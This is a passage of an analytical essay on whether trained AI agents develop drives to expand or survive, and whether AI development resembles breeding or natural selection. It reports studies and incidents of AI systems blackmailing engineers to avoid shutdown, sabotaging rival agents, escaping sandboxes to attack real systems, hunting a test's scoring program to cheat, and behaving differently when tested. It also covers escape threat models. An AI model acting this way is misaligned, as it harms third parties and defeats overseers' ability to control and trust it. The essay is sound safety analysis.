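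Thorstad mentions a game-playing agent for which a means seems to have become a goal. It had learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become less likely in models with broader training, because they understand what people mean. He illustrates this with Stuart Russell's story of an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused on moral grounds.

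If a system plans well and has an ambitious goal with no natural stopping point, it has a reason to acquire resources, almost regardless of whether it was evolved, written by hand or trained. Lineage still affects whether a system has such a goal, and whether it has scruples that hold it back. GPT-4o presumably learned its scruples from people's writing and feedback.

### Second-hand drives

Hunger, fear and ambition evolved in people, who often write about them. A network that learns to predict a novel about a miser has to learn how misers behave, even though it has never been hungry. A model could acquire evolved drives second-hand from such writing, or from stories about machines with a human will to survive. Boudry accepts that models can mimic deceptive people, but denies that this serves any interest of the model's own.

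Base models resemble people in their responses, and further training makes them less similar. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions (post-training is all the training after the base model is complete). The base models matched human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In newer generations of the Qwen model family, the base models became more human-like, but the gap between them and the post-trained versions widened. The comparison concerns human behaviour in general, so it doesn't show that models inherit greed or a fear of death.

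### Changing what a model reads

The best way to test for imitation is to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus millions of invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the training text. For one model, these documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and for the other, systems that behaved well.

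The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action always had practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one situation, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
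|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Resources were equally useful in these situations whichever model was answering, so usefulness can't explain the differences between models. Apart from chance variation between training runs, which Tice and colleagues lacked the budget to measure, the differences must come from the training text. The good examples also helped in situations the documents did not cover, but the bad examples made no difference there. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many stories of rogue machines that a few more add little.

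The good examples still had an effect after post-training. When the instructions asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read them chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model already knows it well. In a post about the work, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, they report that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved models back towards their rates before post-training. A fork might therefore regain tendencies that its parent's developer had trained away.

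Anthropic's researchers think something similar happened to their Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safety training used mostly ordinary conversations and rarely covered agents with tools. In the tests, the models seem to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what they had read about AI. One model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

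In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The experiments don't quite establish this, since good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is better evidence, because removing the suspected cause made bad choices less common.

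### When later training overrides the text

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same idea on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. They then trained both copies, and a third that had been trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The two copies trained on the documents usually behaved alike in conversations, and all three had similar average scores in tests where models acted as agents.

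*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why results vary so much. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens (short fragments of text) about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules and ignore cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the charter's crew and the cheapest crew later differed, the model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. Another model, trained on text about profit-seeking clerks and then fine-tuned on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

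Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, but still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because a model can state a principle it doesn't follow.

Reinforcement learning also reduced the text's influence. In a smaller model, reading about the charter raised the share of choices that followed it by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and assigning crews is much simpler than the work most agents do.

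Pretraining text seems to matter most when later training leaves a choice open. If an agent's training tasks never give it a chance to take more servers than it needs, it may imitate people or machines it has read about that took more than they needed. If the tasks do give it that chance, even a few examples that favour taking more could outweigh a lot of text about restraint.

All of these experiments changed what models read about AI or about invented clerks. None removed stories of human ambition to see whether a model then acquired fewer resources, so the evidence that people's evolved drives reach models through ordinary writing is still indirect. A program that learned chess only by playing against itself would have no such stories to imitate. The experiments do show that the text in a model's lineage can greatly affect its behavior. Tice and colleagues' models had the same design and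 answered the same questions, but changing about 1% of the text lowered the rate of bad choices from 51% to 9%.

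## What tests and incidents show about trained models

To test whether training has given a model an expansionary drive, a researcher could offer it more resources than its task needs, say nothing about taking them, and repeat this in many settings. The researcher could then run the same tests on a second model that differed only in its training. The evidence so far comes from experiments and accidents that meet only some of these conditions. Tests in which researchers tell a model to copy itself measure its ability to do so. Threatening a model with termination, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), gives it a hint about what to do.

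### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model came into conflict over a computer. Researchers started three copies of a Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them four hours to convert a program on a fourth machine from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language and started with no information that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes with each model it tested.

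With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being told to, they began sabotaging their rivals and protecting their own versions. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted self-copying malware.

The models differed much more in how the conflict ended. In some episodes one agent won by force, for example by locking the others out of the machine. In others, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never reached a settlement.

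Truces began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then removed their malicious code, often left written apologies, and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Mythos 5 had the skill to win by force, and in some episodes one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce.

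An agent that locks out its rivals controls more of the machine than a conversion job normally requires. But no agent could finish while the others kept undoing its work, so taking control helped with the task. The fighting did nothing to spread the model, because all three agents ran on identical weights and the number of copies was the same whichever agent won. An animal facing its own clone has a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule it should give way whenever the clone would gain more than the animal would lose. Agents running the older models often fought to the end, although they may not have known that their rivals were copies. Persistence with an assignment explains this better than a drive to reproduce. If the winner went on to take over other machines once its version was running, that would suggest a general drive to gain control.

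The set-up was the same for every model, so the different endings must come from the models themselves. But the experiment can't show which part of their training was responsible, because a newer Claude model may differ from an older one in size, training text, reinforcement learning tasks and safety training all at once.

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they couldn't coordinate, they flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Each agent had a reason to ask more often than the others, so this behavior doesn't require a drive to acquire resources either. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a small excess in each agent can overwhelm a shared system.

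### Survival without a task

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, mostly gave their agents no task, unlike the experiments above. They placed language model agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reaching an energy source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Depending on the experiment, it could also share energy, kill another agent to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

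When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced although their prompt didn't set that goal, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a later experiment, the researchers capped the population at 60. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. An expansionary drive includes continuing after having enough, but exploring uses energy and doesn't necessarily bring in more.

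In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. One Gemini model stopped attacking, while the other still attacked in half of its trials.

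These percentages probably come from only six trials per condition, since all of them are multiples of one-sixth and the averages in the paper also fit that number. GPT-4o would then have gone from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks came from a real survival instinct, because the model's behavior changed once the scenario appeared to be only a game.

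The drop is better evidence for the opposite view, because a single sentence shouldn't remove most of a stable drive. The prompt also states that agents can kill others for their energy, and the reply form has a line for naming a target. The researchers tried milder wordings, such as leaving out "kill", and saw similar behaviour. A stronger check would keep the same rules but present them as a puzzle about counters, with no mention of death or offspring. If the attacks disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause. That would fit the researchers' own explanation that the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

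In another experiment, the agents were given the task of fetching a treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison described in the prompt as deadly, four models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Turning back doesn't prove that an agent puts survival first, because it may expect that dying in the poison would also make it fail the task.

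### Following one model through training

Comparing GPT-4o with Claude can't show the effect of a training method, because the two differ in almost everything. The same problem affects *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues. (The title refers to an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because making them is its only goal.) The paper tested whether models trained mainly by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human feedback, but models from the two groups usually differ in size, data or developer as well.

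Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) avoided this by putting He and colleagues' 76 questions to 16 successive versions of one model, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The questions cover evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, deception and similar behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
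|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 25% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The early peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. The overall decline is better supported. Between the first version and the last, 13 questions stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, from 36% to 22%.

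This reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues point out that such rewards give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Rewarding an agent for keeping a business running might have the opposite effect. The decline may also be partly or wholly due to the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached the limit before they described a plan.

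The questions encourage troubling answers. In one, the model must describe how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not notice. The test therefore measures what a model writes when prompted this way, which may differ from what it does with real tools. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power.

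### Motives in the 2026 break-ins

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The agents collected credentials and used someone else's cloud computer, which from the outside looks like expansion.

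The agents' written reasoning suggests a narrower motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the program that scored the test. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to find a way to cheat that the program would accept. Agents could have more than one motive, and 66 wanted computers or credentials that the whole group could use. METR used an AI model to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results in detail. The interest in the scoring program fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that a model can come to side more with its grader as reinforcement learning continues.

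Some agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. An agent with a strong drive to keep itself running would not do that, though the sacrifice doesn't rule out a drive to benefit the group. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

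Anthropic found a similar focus on the task in four of its own incidents, analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each one, a Claude model broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 went furthest and uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Along the way, it tried to get an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the exercise had nothing to do with money.

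Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points within the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the edits suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

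A model's motives are hard to establish from what it writes. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task.

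### Newer versions and suspicion of tests

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, escaped less often from sandboxes (closed environments that separate an agent from other systems) in the company's controlled tests.

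The fall from about 80% to about 30% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers can change such tendencies from one version to the next, but it does not show how they did it. Changes in training may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's incident assessment reports that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes all the severe incidents with that model to early versions that predated some of its most effective training.

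Part of the improvement may also come from models recognising tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of misbehaviour in the test understates how often it would misbehave elsewhere.

A model can also behave worse when it infers that it is in a test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of an incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated has less reason to avoid harmful actions, so a high rate of them in a test may overstate the danger outside it.

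*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent objects to an experiment that its employer is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These numbers are too small to show a difference, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

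### Which differences come from training

Only some of these comparisons isolate part of a model's lineage.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' four models | Design, questions, most of the text | Text about AI in pretraining |
| Alparslan and colleagues' versions of Olmo 3 | Starting network, questions | Stage of later training |
| Anthropic's added alignment tasks | Test of biased reasoning | Mix of reinforcement learning tasks |
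| Masumori and Ikegami's game sentence | Weights, rules of the grid | One sentence in the prompt |
| Anthropic's conflict experiment | Assignment, machines, time limit | Many parts of training, and possibly size |
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the rebuilt incident | Developer, scenario | Many parts of training, and possibly suspicion of tests |

The first three comparisons give good reason to think that training affects these tendencies, but none measured whether an agent with real tools gathers more resources than it needs. Tice and colleagues' models chose between two written options, Olmo 3 described what it would do, and Anthropic's result concerns biased reasoning. The conflict experiment and the rebuilt incident come closer to measuring this, but their models differed in too many ways to identify a cause.

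### Persistence, role-play or a drive

Task persistence explains most of what agents did with real tools. It predicts that agents will overstep when a task is hard or impossible and stop when overstepping no longer helps. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, and Mythos 5 looked for money only when it needed a phone number. Persistence explains less of the behavior in the survival simulations, where most agents had no task. Role-play explains that behavior better, since one sentence about a game changed what some models did. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's incidents, in which models spent 10 to 34 hours on the technical steps of an exercise.

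The best hint of a more general tendency comes from the Hugging Face agents. METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the broad hope of finding something useful. It classified 44 of the 100 as exploring opportunistically. Training may have turned a useful means into a habit. Giving the same agents tasks they could solve would help settle this. If they still collected credentials they had no use for, across many kinds of task, persistence alone would not explain it.

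## Whether AI development is breeding or natural selection

Even if most trained models overstep only to finish a task, a rare drive to expand could become common over many generations of models if people or programs copied models with that drive more often than others. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether competition would have this effect or whether people control the copying well enough to prevent it.

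### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies compete to use the most effective systems.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the claim about competition with Lewontin's three conditions. He argues that companies will adapt agents to different jobs, so agents will vary. People will copy and imitate the agents that serve them best, so some kinds will spread more than others. Heredity requires only that each version resemble the one before it, and a developer who trains a new model from scratch still reuses old designs and data. He compares this to web browsers, which don't reproduce, but people abandoned Internet Explorer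 for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

To show why selfish agents would win, he compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the second agent to do better because it has more options. The size of its advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose an offence would earn a company an extra $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. If regulators catch 5% of offences, the company gains $5,000 per offence on average. If they catch 15%, it loses $5,000. In that case, an agent that weighs the fine will obey the law, so the looser instruction gives it no advantage.

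Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applies the word to an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. By that standard, a spreadsheet program that replaced clerks was selfish, though it had no drive to expand. Selection could therefore fill the economy with systems that are selfish in this sense without making any of them gather resources beyond what their tasks need.

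In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) partly closes this gap by arguing that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help a system's information spread. He also calls some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection", a stronger claim than the "may" in his paper. But whether power-seeking helps a system spread depends on who decides what gets copied.

### The domestication argument

Boudry and Simon Friederich, of the University of Groningen, raise this objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but the tendency towards selfishness belongs to blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Their own argument runs:

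1. Lewontin's conditions also hold for animals that people breed, and breeders can make animals docile.
2. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, and can partly foresee the results.
3. So the fact that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions gives no reason to expect selfish AI.

Boudry and Friederich call selection under human control "domestication" and test for it by asking who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but argue that it does affect which traits spread.

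A Soviet experiment on foxes shows how much selective breeding can change behavior. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, starting with 30 males and 100 females. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in American Scientist in 1999. The researchers offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. They let only the tamest foxes breed, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. By the twentieth it was 35%, and after 40 years it was 70–80%.

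About 19 out of 20 males among these foxes left no offspring, and this fierce competition made the foxes gentle. The institute later bred a separate line for aggression in much the same way. Boudry and Friederich likewise point out that domesticated animals can be dangerous, as fighting dogs are, and warn that armies could breed dangerous AI while fully controlling its reproduction.

### Darwinian spaces

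Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development is a typical case of natural selection. They borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which compares evolving populations on several dimensions. Clear cases of natural selection cluster in one region of this space, and marginal cases, such as slime molds, lie further out. Today's AI models are close to the clear cases on some dimensions and far from them on others.

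| Dimension | Clear case of natural selection | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional random errors | Practically perfect; changes come from fine-tuning and redesign |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small in some fine-tuning, large in a new design |
| Ancestry | Traits come from one or two parents | Developers also borrow from rivals and from older models |
| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells found the next generation | Developers copy saved files, and most running agents leave nothing behind |
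| Cause of success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Abilities, but also price, marketing and the developer's reputation |
| Direction | Nobody plans the outcome | Developers plan the changes and choose among the results |

Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important of these. They argue that even if the changes were random, an intelligent selector would determine what the process favours.

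Their point about ancestry is less convincing. They argue that natural selection weakens when lineages keep borrowing from each other, but selection still operates on bacteria, which regularly take up genes from unrelated bacteria. Antibiotic resistance spreads this way, and selection favours the resistance gene whichever bacterium carries it. A piece of code that helped agents obtain computing power could likewise spread through many unrelated families of agents.

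### Whether buyers would choose safe systems

No single breeder controls the AI market, so companies might produce systems that none of them wanted. Charles Darwin described a similar process, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a planned result. A company choosing between two versions of its model is closer to methodical selection, while thousands of customers each picking a convenient agent are closer to unconscious selection.

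Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear reactors also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to erode their safety.

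The airline comparison works only when the buyer bears the risk. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline may die in a crash, but a company whose agent takes more than its share of a common computing system may profit while the harm falls on other users. Nuclear power is a closer match because an accident also harms the neighbours. Nuclear regulators could concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in too many ways for that approach to carry over easily.

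They add that a technology with so many uses will face many different demands, and they see no reason why these would together favour selfishness. Yet nearly every buyer wants an agent that finishes the job, and Anthropic's agents and the ones that attacked Hugging Face overstepped mainly to do that. If buyers reward finished tasks and rarely see how an agent finished them, they could unintentionally favour agents that overstep.

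### Evolvable AI and the control of reproduction

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is close to the one between domestication and going feral. They accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. They argue that AI could escape this control and would then evolve much faster than any organism.

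One reason for the speed, according to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Another is that they could reuse existing code, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes. Open Forum describes a language model that predicts which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code that provides them. Malware, by contrast, has relied on people for nearly all its useful new abilities.

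From this they conclude that people must keep centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, and that this control must be "absolute and complete". Partial control might fail. Suppose, for example, that each escaped program makes 200 copies of itself, and defenders delete 99% of them before they can copy themselves. Two survive, so the population doubles every generation. To make it shrink, defenders would have to delete more than 99.5% of the copies.

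Control can therefore work without being absolute, as long as each program leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. But the programs that survive will tend to be the hardest to find, and their copies inherit that advantage, so a deletion rate that is high enough at first may not stay high enough. Centralised control would also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

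In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction between the scenarios and praises the paper's examples, but points out that many of them involve breeding. Researchers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated variation and selection, but people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticism into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues replied by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against irreversible harm. They wanted regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

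In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He grants that a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is, which the precautionary principle can't settle.

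They also argued over a comparison with the origin of COVID-19. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that wild selection had shaped the virus's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was that experts knew how new diseases pass from animals to people and governments could have regulated those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

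The two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because a few million generations of competition could make such agents dangerous. He also expects that people would need domesticated AI to hunt down any that went feral.

### Seeming docile and being docile

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and could miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that all breeding relied on outward traits until recently. Dog breeders produced gentle dogs without knowing anything about genes, and Belyaev's team selected foxes purely on their behaviour.

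This reply is fair for ordinary behaviour but not for rare failures. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 such failures. Every copy of the model also has the same flaw, whereas a dog that bites without warning is a single animal.

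Breeders can also change traits they weren't watching. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Similarly, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), charging agents for the length of their output also made them far less accurate.

A harder problem is that AI systems may behave well only when they detect a test. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection is circular. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if the hidden trait built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

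The charge of circularity fails for Cicala and colleagues' Z80 programs. Some of them evolved to behave differently under test, although they had no motives to hide. This happened because selection favoured one behaviour during the test and another during the rest of a program's life.

The point about gradual build-up is stronger. Suppose 80 models are docile and 5 secretly gather resources, which helps them finish more tasks, so people copy them 10% more often. The secret gatherers start at 6% of the population and reach 52% after 30 generations. But if developers catch and discard one in ten of them each generation, their share slowly falls (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). If secret gathering doubled the number of copies, developers would have to catch more than half of the gatherers each generation to make their share fall.

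Even quite poor tests can therefore work when the hidden trait brings only a small advantage. But they have to keep improving, because the gatherers that remain will be the ones the tests miss most often.

In his rejoinder, Boudry also argues that language models don't deceive anyone in the biological sense, because whether a model's deception succeeds has no effect on its future copies. That is doubtful in a market, where, as Hendrycks points out, a product can win users by only appearing useful. If one model admits that it failed a task and another convincingly reports success, customers who can't check the work may keep the model that misled them, and its developer may build the next version from it, whether or not the model wants this.

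### What would turn breeding into an ecosystem

Some AI systems already supply their own variation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, described by Lo and Zhao, agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. This is still breeding as long as researchers choose the benchmark and own the computers, just as it would be if a dog breeder let a computer suggest the matings. It would stop being breeding if agents could obtain a place to run and start new copies there without anyone's approval.

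Rana and Singh want regulators to assess five properties of an agent and the software around it:

- It can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has a source of variation, such as rewriting its prompts or merging models.
- Rewards, benchmarks, market success or the avoidance of deletion favour some versions over others.
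- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud computing account.

They give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run.

These properties show whether a system can evolve but not who controls it. A company's fleet of agents could have all five even if the company approves and deletes each agent individually. Rana and Singh's proposed limits on release come closer to separating the two scenarios. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to sign each variant so that they could revoke it. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records of the agents' prompts, memories, tools and merged models. An investigator could use these records to check whether the variants that gather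 more resources also leave more descendants.

Human control could also weaken without any AI escaping. Hendrycks expects people to check agents carefully at first and to stop after months without errors, because checking is expensive. If a company let an AI system decide which agents to copy, and approved its choices without looking, the company would no longer be selecting the agents, even though it still owned the machines. Boudry and Friederich reply that this need not lead to blind selection, since an intelligent AI could plan its successors' evolution too. But the AI's criteria might not be the ones people would have chosen.

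### Whether selection eventually overrides design

*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no designer, however intelligent, can escape selection, because all code exists in some physical form and whichever code ends up existing more has been selected for. On this view, even an advanced AI that wrote all its own successors could not exempt them from selection.

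This is close to true by definition, so it can't show how strongly selection will act or in what direction. By the Price equation, selection changes nothing in a population without variation, and designers can remove nearly all accidental variation. Suppose each bit in a trillion-bit file has a one-in-a-million chance of being copied wrongly. A single copy would contain about a million errors. If a program makes five independent copies and takes the majority value for each bit, it will make about one error in 100,000 generations. This method protects a system that is meant to stay the same, but developers want their models to change.

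Boudry and Friederich predict the opposite trend. They note that people have brought livestock breeding and much of culture under deliberate control, and they expect superintelligent AI to leave even less of its own evolution to chance. This is plausible for one planner with no rivals. If several planners compete, each can design its successors carefully, but selection still affects whose designs spread, as it does among companies.

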